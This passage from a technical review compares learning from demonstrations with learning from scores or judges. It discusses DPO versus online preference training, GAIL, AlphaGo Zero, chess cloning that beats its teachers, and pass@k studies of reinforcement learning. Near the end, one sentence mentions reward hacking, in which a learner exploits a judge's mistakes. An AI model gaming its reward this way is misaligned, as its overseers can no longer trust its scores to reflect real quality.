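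By the theorem, the two methods always produce the same policy if the available reward functions are exactly the log-probabilities of the available policies and both methods optimise perfectly. The best-fitting reward is then the logarithm of the best-fitting policy, and the second stage undoes the logarithm. The result holds for any number of preferences, even unrepresentative ones. A version with a KL penalty also requires the policy class to contain the best of all possible policies.

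A related proof concerns SPIN, an algorithm that learns from demonstrations by treating the teacher's answer as preferred and the learner's own answer as rejected. In SPIN's linear form, the average update is identical to that of ordinary cloning, because lowering the probability of the learner's own answers regardless of their quality is a policy gradient with a constant score, which averages to zero.

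### Ruling out other explanations

To test where the theorem fails in practice, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise online posts. They used DPO's update rule for both offline and online training, and started the policy and the reward model from the same checkpoint, with the same human preferences. In online training, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. Only the training pairs differed, but the online version won more often when GPT-4o judged the summaries. Online training also improved a policy that had already been trained offline with DPO on the same preferences.

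One possible explanation is that the learner's own samples are valuable in themselves, but this doesn't account for how samples with guessed labels could help. Another is that DPO fails to keep the policy close to its starting point. But both versions used the same penalty, and other groups had found that adding a stronger penalty to DPO doesn't fully close the gap.

The extra samples might instead make the optimisation easier, as filling in redundant squares makes a Sudoku easier to solve. If so, adding more should help further. Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of online training pairs by adding new prompts, and the win rate barely changed.

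Reward models might also benefit more than policies from varied data. To test this, the team collected new preferences by having GPT-4o choose between summaries from the initial policy only. Online training still improved the DPO policy.

Previous researchers had proposed that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers. Swamy and colleagues confirmed this but found that the reward models were also more accurate on familiar ones, which the proposal doesn't explain.

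### The simpler judge

Their own explanation starts from the *generation-verification gap*, the difference in difficulty between producing a good output and recognising one. A judge of routes through a maze only has to check that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy that produces routes needs to know the right direction in every cell. Computer scientists know many problems where a proposed solution is quick to check but nobody has a quick way to find one.

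A judge can be quick to run and still take as much data to learn as a policy. If the reward model and the policy are networks of the same size, there are as many possible judges as possible policies, so under the standard theory both take the same number of examples to learn. Swamy and colleagues therefore add an assumption that training finds simple functions from fewer examples, even when the network could represent complicated ones. They list several proposed reasons for this but don't rely on any one of them.

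Under these two conditions, fitting a reward model selects a simple judge. Reinforcement learning then needs to search only the policies that are best for some simple judge, a small part of all possible policies. The direct method searches the whole set. According to the paper, it can't narrow the search in the same way because a policy's next-token probabilities have to account for everything that might follow, while a reward model scores the finished answer.

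This resolves the puzzle without violating the data processing inequality, which limits what an ideal learner could extract from the preferences. Real learners extract less. Favouring simple judges also adds an assumption about the task that isn't in the data. If that assumption is true, it can make up for some of the lost information.

Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and that a much larger one was no better. This suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. They then looked for tasks where online training should lose its advantage. One was writing two-word summaries, which takes so little planning that it should be about as hard as judging them. On this task, online training improved the DPO policy's win rate by at most about 1 percentage point.

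In the other test, the score was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a person's reference summary appears, in order, in the model's summary. A judge needs the reference text to compute this score, and a policy that had the text could write it out. Online training did not improve the policy, but a further round of DPO improved it slightly, so the policy had not reached its limit.

These are good tests because the explanation could have failed them, but neither rules out other explanations. With only two words to write, a policy also has less to discover by trying its own answers. A reward model can't guess the reference summary of a post it hasn't seen, so the ROUGE-L result would follow from any account in which a poor judge gives poor guidance. The evidence also comes from only one kind of task.

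If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear with unlimited data, because enough preferences would determine the right policy without a judge. In Swamy and colleagues' summarisation experiments, the advantage stayed at 10 to 12 points of win rate as they varied the size of the preference set. They take this to mean that even their full dataset was far too small to determine the policy.

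### Learning what counts as correct from demonstrations

The same idea applies when the data contain no judgements. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) consider questions with many acceptable answers. A mathematics problem, for example, can have millions of correct solutions that differ in wording. The learner sees one acceptable answer to each training question and must give an acceptable answer to each new one.

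Theories of cloning usually assume that the teacher belongs to a small class of possible policies. Joshi and colleagues assume instead that the rule for which answers are acceptable belongs to a small class of possible rewards, $\mathcal R$, and place no limit on how the teacher chooses among acceptable answers. When the teacher is always right, this is a weaker assumption, because any class of teachers can be turned into a class of rules that is no larger, by giving each teacher a rule that accepts exactly the answers that teacher might give.

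Knowing the rule for correct answers doesn't identify the teacher, because many different teachers can follow the same rule. Suppose a question asks for a prime between 10 and 20, which has four correct answers. Even if the teacher always picks with equal probability from a fixed subset of those answers, there are 15 possible subsets. Ten questions with four correct answers each allow about 577 billion such teachers, all following the rule "answer with a prime".

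### A worked case

Suppose each question is a range of whole numbers, and the learner must name an acceptable number in the range. The acceptable numbers are the primes, but the learner is told only that the rule is one of four: prime, odd, multiple of 3 or multiple of 5.

The usual approach maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations over all policies that follow one of the four rules. If the teacher answers 17 for the range 10–20, the learner reproduces 17 for that range. But it may answer 21 for 20–30, because 17 is also consistent with the rule "odd". More demonstrations don't help if they are all odd primes, because the likelihood still doesn't rule out 21 for a range the learner hasn't seen.

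Joshi and colleagues prove that this failure can occur with only two rules and two possible answers, however many demonstrations there are. They show that at least one of the policies with the highest likelihood does badly, so cloning is not guaranteed to succeed. A neural network trained on thousands of primes might still well generalise correctly.

A natural fix is to allow only one policy per rule, which chooses uniformly among the answers the rule accepts. This can fail even on a single question. Suppose the true rule accepts 101 answers, a false rule accepts 100, and the only answer they share is the one the teacher always gives. The false rule's policy assigns that answer probability 1/100, while the true rule's policy assigns it 1/101. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the false rule, whose policy is right 1% of the time.

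In Joshi and colleagues' own method, the learner starts by giving every rule a weight of 1. For each question, it picks the answer whose accepting rules have the greatest total weight. After seeing the teacher's answer, it removes every rule that rejects that answer and doubles the weight of any remaining rule that rejects the learner's answer. For the range 10–20, the learner answers 15, which three of the four rules accept, and the teacher then answers 17.

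| Rule | Accepts 15 | Accepts 17 | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime | No | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| Odd | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Multiple of 3 | Yes | No | 1 | 0 |
| Multiple of 5 | Yes | No | 1 | 0 |

When the learner has to choose a number from 20–30, the two remaining rules, "prime" and "odd", both accept 23 and 29, so it chooses one of them and is right. It will keep choosing odd primes whenever the range contains one. It may never find out which rule is correct, but the ambiguity of rewards inferred from behaviour does no harm here because its choices satisfy both rules.

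The learner makes at most $\log_2|\mathcal R|$ mistakes, even though nobody ever tells it that 15 was wrong. That limit is two mistakes with four rules and ten with 1,024. Because the learner chooses the answer with the most support, doubling adds no more weight than the method removes, so the total weight never rises above its starting value of $|\mathcal R|$. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true rule, and that weight can't exceed the total. In the worst case, a simple majority vote among the surviving rules makes at least 511 mistakes with 1,024 rules.

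A learner that only has to give acceptable answers can do without most of the demonstrations needed to identify the true rule, which numbered in the thousands in Sharma's circle example. It benefits from knowing what kinds of rule are possible, even though it never receives a score. Evaluation can therefore help a learner organise what it learns from demonstrations, as well as provide a training signal directly.

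To handle new questions, Joshi and colleagues run the method once through $m$ demonstrations and answer each new question with the policy from a randomly chosen step. If the teacher is always right, the error rate is at most about $\log|\mathcal R|/m$. If the teacher falls short of the best possible score by $\Delta$ on average, the learner falls short of the teacher by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\Delta\log|\mathcal R|}{m}}+\frac{\log|\mathcal R|}{m}$$

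They credit a similar method to Syed and Schapire (2007), whose analysis gives the slower square-root rate even for perfect teachers.

Neither bound depends on how many answers are possible or acceptable. In the extreme case where the rule accepts every answer, the learner succeeds without any demonstrations, but no number of demonstrations would let it match a particular teacher's habits on an endless supply of new questions.

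This method is hard to apply to language models because it keeps a separate weight for every rule. Its running time therefore grows with $|\mathcal R|$, which for a neural network is exponential in the number of parameters. The guarantee is also weak for a class that large. A judge with a billion parameters of 32 bits each could be any of $2^{32\text{ billion}}$ functions, so the bound is uninformative without tens of billions of demonstrations. The bound would be useful only if the judges worth considering form a much smaller class, which is close to what Swamy and colleagues assume.

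### What a second answer changes

Joshi and colleagues' bound for imperfect teachers contains a square root that their bound for perfect teachers lacks. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* proves that a learner allowed only one answer can't avoid the square root in general, and gives a simple example in which a second answer removes it.

Suppose one of two answers is right, and the teacher gives the right one 52% of the time. A learner allowed only one answer needs about 1,700 demonstrations to be 95% sure which one the teacher favours. A learner allowed two answers can give both, so it includes the right one without seeing any demonstrations. It only has to include the plausible answers, not estimate a small difference in how often the teacher gives each.

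Allowing more than two answers reduces the requirement further, because the part that depends on the number of rules is proportional to $\log|\mathcal R|/\log k$ for $k$ answers. Going from 2 answers to 16 cuts that part to a quarter. This further reduction can disappear if one policy has to do well under every candidate rule at once, but the benefit of the second answer remains.

When the learner gives two answers, the user or a program still has to recognise the better one, and so supplies an evaluation that the learner never had in training.

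### Scored attempts against correct solutions

Joshi and colleagues compare two ways of learning from demonstrations, whereas *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares demonstrations with scores. One learner receives $n$ correct solutions from an expert. The other receives scores for $n$ attempts by its own starting model and never sees the expert. Setlur and colleagues place two conditions on the starting model instead of assuming that judging is easier to learn.

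Each learner can write up to $H$ tokens per problem. It scores 0 per token until its solution contains the right answer, then 1 for every remaining token. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, an attempt that reaches the right answer after 3,000 scores about 7,000, and one that takes 9,000 scores about 1,000.

The first condition, *heterogeneity*, requires that the choices the model makes along the way lead to very different final scores. Some correct solutions are then direct and others wander. The second, *anti-concentration*, requires a reasonable chance of an attempt that is clearly better than average. For problem $x$, with average score $\mu_x$ and heterogeneity $\sigma_x^2$, it states that

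$$\Pr\big[r(\tau)\ge \mu_x+\sigma_x\sqrt{\kappa_x}\big]\ge c$$

where $\tau$ is an attempt, $c$ is a constant and $\kappa_x$ measures how far the best available expert departs from the starting model.

Heterogeneity is bad for imitation because the learner sees a mixture of quick and slow solutions, all correct, and has too little data to learn how the expert chooses among them. Setlur and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every method that uses only demonstrations falls short of the expert by at least about $H/\sqrt n$. With scores, a learner can tell quick solutions from slow ones, and anti-concentration ensures that there are some quick ones to find. Their method keeps every judge that fits the observed scores closely enough, then picks the policy whose lowest score from any of those judges is highest. Its shortfall is at most about $H/n$.

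If $n$ grows in proportion to $H$, the shortfall from demonstrations grows as $\sqrt H$, while the shortfall from scores stays constant. When $H$ and $n$ are both 10,000, the shortfalls are 100 and 1, ignoring constants. The maximum score is $H$, so these are 1% and 0.01% of it. As $H$ grows, the gap between the two shortfalls widens in tokens but shrinks as a share of the maximum score.

This is consistent with Joshi and colleagues' result, an error proportional to $1/m$ from demonstrations alone, because the teachers differ. Setlur and colleagues' expert always reaches the right answer but not always quickly, so it is imperfect by their score, and Joshi and colleagues' bound for imperfect teachers also contains a square root. If the expert always took the quickest route, there would be no heterogeneity and the lower bound on imitation would vanish. The separation is therefore between scores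 and imperfect demonstrations. The upper bound for scores also contains a factor of $\log|\mathcal R|$, so the size of the class of judges still matters, even though the argument doesn't require judging to be easier than solving.

Setlur and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial task in which a correct response had to contain a hidden five-token sequence that depended on the problem. A GPT-2 model trained to copy the expert fell further behind it as the token budget grew. A model trained by reinforcement learning nearly matched the expert until the budget became large, when the learned judge probably became less accurate. Cloning did better when the starting model had low heterogeneity.

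A later experiment used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on the MATH problems. The imitation data consisted of search records, each with a random number of wrong solutions followed by a right one. The other method trained a judge on marked attempts and had it choose the best of several new solutions. With the same amount of data, the judge method used tokens about eight times as efficiently as imitation, and with the same token budget, it used training data about six times as efficiently. Imitation again did better on the problems with the lowest heterogeneity.

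The MATH comparison is less direct than the theorem. Reinforcement learning with large budgets was too expensive, so the judge was used while the model answered test problems, whereas the cloned model answered without one. The cloned model had also been trained on records that deliberately included failed attempts. In the same study, selection by a judge outperformed s1, a reasoning model trained on another model's solutions, when both could write the same number of tokens. This comparison also combines a difference in training with a difference in how the models used their tokens.

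### A judge that can't do the task

Part of Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that a policy fitted directly to preferences has to learn the harder skill of writing good answers. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, challenge this step. Any language model $\pi$ can serve as a judge if it scores an answer by how much more probable the answer has become since the start of training:

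$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

This is an *implicit reward model*, the kind DPO trains. An *explicit reward model* produces a score through a small output layer added to the network. With the same data, loss and starting network, explicit models usually rank answers more accurately. A common suggestion was that implicit models are less accurate because they have to learn to generate right answers as well as recognise them.

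Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can learn to judge answers without learning to produce right ones. To score every right answer above every wrong one by a margin $\delta$, the policy's chance of producing a right answer needs to increase by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If that chance starts at one in a billion and $\delta/\beta=2$, making every right answer about 7.4 times as probable is enough for perfect judgement, but the policy will still produce a right answer less than once in 100 million attempts.

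They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but computer scientists know no quick general way to find one. After training on pairs of valid and invalid routes, an implicit reward model based on Pythia-1B ranked new pairs with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%. But the implicit model never produced a valid route when asked for one, even for networks from its training set.

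Their alternative explanation is that implicit models rely more than explicit models on the particular words in an answer. Raising an implicit model's score for one answer can leave its score for a paraphrase unchanged or lower it, because the paraphrase uses different tokens. An explicit model scores the network's internal representation of the whole answer, which may be similar for both. In tests with six language models, explicit models did better on answers that had been paraphrased or translated. Implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and programming problems, which were unlike anything in the training data.

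The theorem refutes one version of the gap argument, the claim that a policy must be a poor judge because it could judge well only if it could generate well. It therefore undermines Swamy and colleagues' explanation of why their direct models judged less accurately. It doesn't affect the fact that checking can be easier than finding, which the Hamiltonian-cycle experiment depends on. It also doesn't affect Joshi and colleagues' result, which concerns the number of possible rules rather than how a language model represents them.

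If a DPO policy can rank answers well but seldom produces the best ones, its own rankings could be used to improve it. This may help to explain why further training improves DPO policies. Swamy and colleagues found that DPO policies improved when a DPO model selected the best of their samples, though an explicit reward model selected better ones.

### Where judging is no easier than doing

For some tasks that people can judge, a judge is still little or no easier to learn than a policy. If every question has exactly one acceptable answer, each pass-fail rule corresponds to exactly one policy that always passes. There are then as many possible rules as perfect policies, so the statistical advantage of Joshi and colleagues' approach disappears. Checking an answer may still take less computation than finding one. A Sudoku, for example, has one solution, which is much quicker to check than to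 work out.

When there are only a few options, a judge that can score them all is already a policy, because it can pick the one with the highest score. Swamy and colleagues make this argument about very short outputs. It fits the chess experiments, where models learned about as much from each label giving a move's value as from each label naming the best move.

The difficulty of judging also depends on what the score measures. It is easy to check that a delivery route visits every address and is under 100 kilometres long. Nobody knows a quick general way to check that it is the shortest possible route, because that means ruling out every alternative. A score based on length is easy to compute and can help a learner find shorter routes, but it doesn't show whether an even shorter one exists.

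## Which problems each signal can be applied to

Unlike imitation, evaluation can be applied to tasks that nobody can demonstrate, as long as someone can judge the results. For example, a person can score delivery routes by their length without being able to find a short one.

The claim that evaluation applies to more problems than imitation has two parts: every problem with a capable teacher can also have an evaluator, and some problems have an evaluator but no capable teacher. Most arguments concern the second part, but the first isn't obvious either. For example, an average chess player can show how average players move, but could hardly grade how typical a single move is.

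### Turning a demonstrator into a score

When a problem has demonstrations but no evaluator, a learner can build one from the demonstrations by scoring how closely its own outputs resemble the teacher's. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) showed how to do this from recorded demonstrations, without further access to the teacher or a reward.

Their method trains two networks in alternation. A *discriminator* looks at a situation and an action and estimates the probability $D$ that the learner, not the teacher, produced them. The policy then trains by reinforcement learning with $-\log D$ as its reward, so it earns more for actions that look like the teacher's. Together the two networks solve

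$$\min_\pi\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{teacher}}[\log(1-D(s,a))]-\lambda H(\pi)$$

where $H$ is a bonus for variety. In the prime-number example, suppose the teacher always answers 17 and the learner does so 5% of the time. The best discriminator gives 17 a value of 0.05/1.05, or about 0.048, and gives every other answer a value of 1. The learner therefore earns about 3.04 for 17 and nothing for anything else. Leaving the variety bonus aside, it ends up always answering 17.

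Ho and Ermon also proved that inferring a cost from demonstrations and then running reinforcement learning on it amounts to finding a policy that meets each situation, and takes each action there, about as often as the demonstrator does. The match is exact if nothing restricts the inferred cost. In this sense, imitation is a special case of evaluation in which the score measures closeness to a demonstrator.

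In nine simulated control tasks, Ho and Ermon's method usually needed fewer demonstrations than cloning. On a walking humanoid, it matched the expert with every number of demonstrations tested, while cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance. But the method needed about as much practice in the simulator as reinforcement learning had needed to train the experts from the tasks' true reward functions. Cloning needs no practice, so a learner with only a hospital's past records, and no patients or simulator to practise on, can clone the doctors' decisions but can't use Ho and Ermon's method.

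Every teacher can be turned into an evaluator, but the resulting evaluator contains no information about the task beyond the demonstrations. In the example above, it gives the correct answer 11 the same reward as the incorrect answer 15.

Getting demonstrations from an evaluator is harder than getting scores from a demonstrator, which lets the learner score any output immediately. A learner with an evaluator can make its own demonstrations by keeping the attempts that pass, but it has to generate those attempts itself. At a pass rate of $p$, it takes $1/p$ attempts on average to find one that passes, and for some problems the search would never end.

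### A backflip that people could only recognise

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues set out to train systems on tasks where people can "only recognize the desired behavior, but not necessarily demonstrate it". Their best-known example is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. A person has no natural way to demonstrate a movement for a body so unlike their own. An animator could perhaps pose the robot through a flip frame by frame, but the policy has to output forces at the joints, which the poses don't supply. It is also unclear how to write a formula that rewards a good backflip.

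The method has three parts, which run at the same time. The robot moves under its current policy. A person watches pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them. A reward model fits these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, using the total reward it predicts for each clip, and the policy trains on the predicted rewards. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the Hopper robot could flip, land upright and flip again. Each comparison allows four responses and so carries at most 2 bits, which means the person supplied at most 1,800 bits in total.

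The same method trained a two-legged robot to run on one leg using 800 comparisons. In the driving game Enduro, a policy learned to stay level with other cars from 1,300 comparisons, though changes in the background disrupted this behaviour. Christiano and colleagues gave the feedback for these new behaviours themselves and judged the results from video, so the evidence is qualitative. They also tested the method on eight standard robotics tasks, hiding the true rewards from the learner. With 700 human comparisons per task, it nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward.

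### AlphaGo Zero and a network trained on human moves

Go has both strong human players and an exact rule for who has won, so either signal can be used. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, compares the two signals using networks of the same design. One network learned to predict strong human players' moves from online server records, and eventually predicted 60.4% of moves correctly on test positions. The other, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and learned only from games against itself.

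The self-taught program overtook the one trained on human games within 24 hours, although it remained worse at predicting human moves. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and had learned partly from human games.

A larger AlphaGo Zero network, trained for 40 days, reached an Elo rating of 5,185, against 4,858 for AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm but started from human games. AlphaGo Zero won their match by 89 games to 11, close to the 87% that the rating gap predicts. This comparison isolates the effect of human games less well, because Master also used hand-designed descriptions of the board.

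AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later chose previously unknown variations over them. It was slow to learn ladders, the long capturing sequences that human beginners pick up early. Silver and Hassabis (2017) concluded in *AlphaGo Zero* that the technique is "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

The result needs some care, because AlphaGo Zero's policy learned by a kind of imitation. Before each move, the program ran 1,600 simulated continuations, guided by the network, and so arrived at better move probabilities $\boldsymbol\pi$ than the network's own, $\mathbf p$. Training then minimised

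$$\ell=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol\pi^\top\log\mathbf p+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $z$ is the game's result, $v$ is the network's prediction of it, and the last term discourages large parameters. The middle term is the cloning loss, with the search as teacher. The search was a much better player than the network alone, which had a rating of only 3,055 when it chose moves without looking ahead. The evaluator and the search together produced a demonstrator slightly ahead of the learner, and each round of training made the next demonstrator stronger.

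AlphaGo Zero could learn without human demonstrations because the rules of Go let a program simulate any continuation exactly and score any finished game with almost no computation. A task where each attempt takes a week in a laboratory doesn't meet those conditions.

### Can a clone beat its teachers?

Silver and colleagues suggested that human data may impose a ceiling on systems that learn from it. In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord predicts only that the progress of models learning mainly from human text will slow near the top of the human range, where they have run out of techniques to copy. He compares this to a country whose growth slows once it has caught up with richer ones.

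A clone can outperform its teachers. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the next move in online chess games, using no scores and only games by players whose ratings stayed below a limit. The networks trained with limits of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500.

A clone can outplay its teachers by taking what amounts to a majority vote of their moves. Suppose that in some position each teacher plays the best move 40% of the time and otherwise chooses at random among six blunders, each with a probability of 10%. A perfect clone reproduces these frequencies and plays no better than its teachers. But a user can lower the model's *temperature*, which makes it favour its most probable option more strongly. Near zero, the clone plays the best move every time, because the teachers' mistakes are spread over six moves and none is as common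 as the best move.

Zhang and colleagues proved that some sharpening of this kind is necessary in their setting, where every teacher is equally likely to face any position. Without it, the clone's expected score is the average of its teachers' scores, which can't exceed the best of them. In their experiments, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched a strong engine's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The average gain in winning chances was only about 2 percentage points per move, but much larger in a few positions, where a weak player might make a losing mistake.

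The vote fails when teachers make the same mistake. If every teacher makes the same tempting blunder 60% of the time, the clone at low temperature makes it every time and plays worse than any of them. Averaging also helps less when the teachers are skilled, because there is less error to average out. The network trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating, and Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of its training games. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy 1500 player, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a noisy 2000 player. They add that the effect is not evidence that a clone can devise solutions beyond those of human experts.

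In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways a model trained by imitation can outperform the experts it copies: voting, skill selection and skill generalisation. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, on paragraphs about fictional people and places, written by simulated experts with different knowledge and errors. Voting alone worked well when the experts' errors were independent. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at the lowest temperature, but only about 20% at a temperature of 1.

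Skill selection depends on who writes about what. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 50% of cryptography questions correctly, a cryptographer does the reverse, and each writes 80% of the text in their own field. With equal numbers of questions in each field, both experts average 70%. A clone that reproduces the mixture gives the specialist's answer 80% of the time and scores $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.5$, or 82%, without any lowering of the temperature. For two experts $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues prove that this kind of gain requires

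$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big]>0$$

where $r_x(f_a)$ is expert $a$'s expected score on question $x$ and $g(a\mid x)$ is the share of text on that question that $a$ wrote. In words, the better expert on a question must tend to be the one who writes about it.

In skill generalisation, a model combines facts when no single expert knows them all. One expert might know the city where a person was born, and another might know which country that city is in. A model that has learned both facts, and how to combine such facts, may be able to name the person's country of birth even though neither expert could.

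An imitator can therefore outperform its best teacher, and by how much depends on how well it combines what it has copied. But a vote can't select a move that no teacher plays, and the other two routes also need the relevant pieces to appear somewhere in the data. Training on scores doesn't require this. AlphaGo Zero came to prefer its new corner sequences because they won games, even though no human had played them.

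### When a judge is not enough

A learner with a judge may still not improve, because if almost none of its attempts pass, it has almost nothing to reinforce. The backflip and Go both avoid this problem. A person comparing two clips can prefer the one in which the robot leans further back, even if neither contains a backflip. In self-play, one side wins every game, however badly both play.

The driving game Enduro shows how much graded judgement can help. A car that drives at random seldom passes another, and the game's score gave no credit for coming close, so a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trained on that score made poor progress. Christiano and colleagues' human judges tended to reward any progress towards passing, and the policy that learned from their comparisons did better. At least for that algorithm, human judgements worked on a problem where the score worked poorly,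 even though they were less exact.

Many valuable tasks also lack a reliable judge. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (M and Karmakar, 2026) sets three requirements for one: its approvals should reliably reflect what is true, it should take far fewer resources to run than the work it checks, and a learner trained against it shouldn't be able to get false claims approved. M and Karmakar argue that such judges exist only where formal rules determine what is correct, as in games, running programs and formal proofs. Proofs show especially clearly that evaluation can apply to problems with no known solution to imitate, since a program can check a proof that nobody yet knows how to write. M and Karmakar cite AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that used the proof checker Lean on millions of formalised problems and reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

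Their example of a claim without such a judge is "this drug target is promising". Clinical trials may settle it eventually, but waiting years for each score is impractical when training requires thousands. Human judges struggle with much simpler tasks if they see too little. In the video game Q\*bert, Christiano and colleagues' method never got past the first level with human comparisons, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

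An unreliable judge can still be useful. M and Karmakar calculate how much is lost when a learner writes $N$ answers and keeps the one the judge rates highest. If the judge's scores $P$ and the true quality $G$ follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, both in standard units, then the chosen answer has an expected quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[G_{\text{chosen}}]=\rho\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i\le N}P_i\Big]$$

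In a simplified model of choosing the best of $N$ answers, a judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality delivers half the improvement of a perfect judge. The improvement grows slowly with $N$, so this judge needs nearly 3,000 answers to match what a perfect judge achieves with 16. M and Karmakar found that the model predicted the behaviour of real judges badly. Language models whose scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with true quality achieved 74% of a perfect judge's result when choosing among 32 programs, because they were good at picking out the top answers. The simplified model also leaves out reward hacking, in which training teaches the learner to exploit the judge's mistakes.

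### Goals that step-by-step rewards cannot express

Reinforcement learning usually assumes a *Markov reward*, which depends on the current situation and action but not on what happened earlier. Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that some simple goals cannot be expressed as a Markov reward. One of their examples is the goal of always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

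On a circular track, no Markov reward can make "always clockwise" and "always anticlockwise" the only optimal policies. If both are optimal, then at every point on the track a step in either direction begins an optimal path, so the two steps are equally good. A policy that goes clockwise at some points and anticlockwise at others therefore takes a best available step each time, so it is also optimal, even though it breaks the rule of always going in the same direction.

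The reward for a double backflip has to reflect how many times the robot has already rotated. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports that Hopper learned from 300 human comparisons to turn over twice in each jump when the reward model could take the robot's earlier movements into account. An agent with a Markov reward failed to learn the move.

This limit applies to rewards without memory, not to evaluation in general. A judge who watches the whole episode can tell whether the agent kept to one direction. Designers can also add the first direction taken to the agent's description of its situation, and a Markov reward is then enough. Language models mostly avoid the problem because their situation at each token includes all the text so far. Imitation has the same weakness. If one teacher always goes clockwise and another always goes anticlockwise, a clone trained on both without memory will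 choose a direction at random at every step and follow neither teacher.

### Does reinforcement learning go beyond its base model?

A policy gradient strengthens what the learner already does, so it might make a language model more reliable without teaching it to solve anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after reinforcement learning by *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If a model solves problem $x$ with probability $p_x$ per attempt, then

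$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}_x\big[1-(1-p_x)^k\big]$$

With $k=1$, this is ordinary accuracy. With a large $k$, it measures how many problems the model can solve at all, however rarely.

In a hypothetical test with two problems, a model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time before training. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. Its average success rate with one attempt per problem (pass@1) has risen from 16% to 45%, but its rate with 256 attempts (pass@256) has fallen from 99.7% to 50%. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models were ahead with few attempts, but the original models caught up and passed them as the number of attempts grew. By contrast, models that had learned from a stronger model's solutions could solve problems they could not solve before.

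One objection is that lucky guesses can count as successes when $k$ is large. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would get about 64% of the problems right at least once in 1,024 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt only if another language model also judges its reasoning to be correct. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead on this exam even for large $k$. But guessing can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand and saw the same pattern in programming, where a random guess has almost no chance of passing the tests.

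Another objection is that the training runs were too short and too narrow. *ProRL* (2025), from the chip company Nvidia, describes a small model trained for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest, and on some mathematics tests the range of problems the model could solve still shrank. The starting model had already learned by imitating a stronger model's reasoning, so this training built on imitation.

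Part of the disagreement is about what "beyond the base model" means. A language model gives every possible answer some probability above zero, so no answer is outside its range, but a solution with a probability of one in a billion almost certainly won't appear in 1,024 attempts. Training can still reach that solution if easier successes gradually make it more likely, and AlphaGo Zero's progress from random play shows how far this process can go. Yue and colleagues' results are good evidence that this mostly didn't happen in the runs they studied, and ProRL's are good evidence that it sometimes can in longer and more varied runs.

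### Four cases

Tasks vary in how many resources it takes to demonstrate or judge them and how reliably people can do so, and this can change. For example, a drug target becomes easy to judge once the trials are over. Any task with demonstrations can also be judged, in a sense, by how closely an output resembles them, so the table below counts only ways of judging that don't rely on this resemblance. Its example of a task with demonstrations but no such way of judging is imitating ordinary chess players within a narrow band of ratings, as the program Maia does. People supply millions of these games, but no one can mark a single move right or wrong on whether it is typical.

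| Can someone show it? | Can someone judge it? | Example | Signal that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | School mathematics problems | Either, or imitation first and scores afterwards |
| Yes | No | Playing chess like a person with a rating of 1100 | Imitation, or a score for resemblance to the demonstrations |
| No | Yes | A backflip by a one-legged robot | Evaluation, if the learner sometimes succeeds or the judge can rank its failures |
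| No | No | Picking a drug target that will succeed, before any trials | Neither, until results arrive or someone finds a cheaper test |

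## Training on the learner's own outputs or on the teacher's

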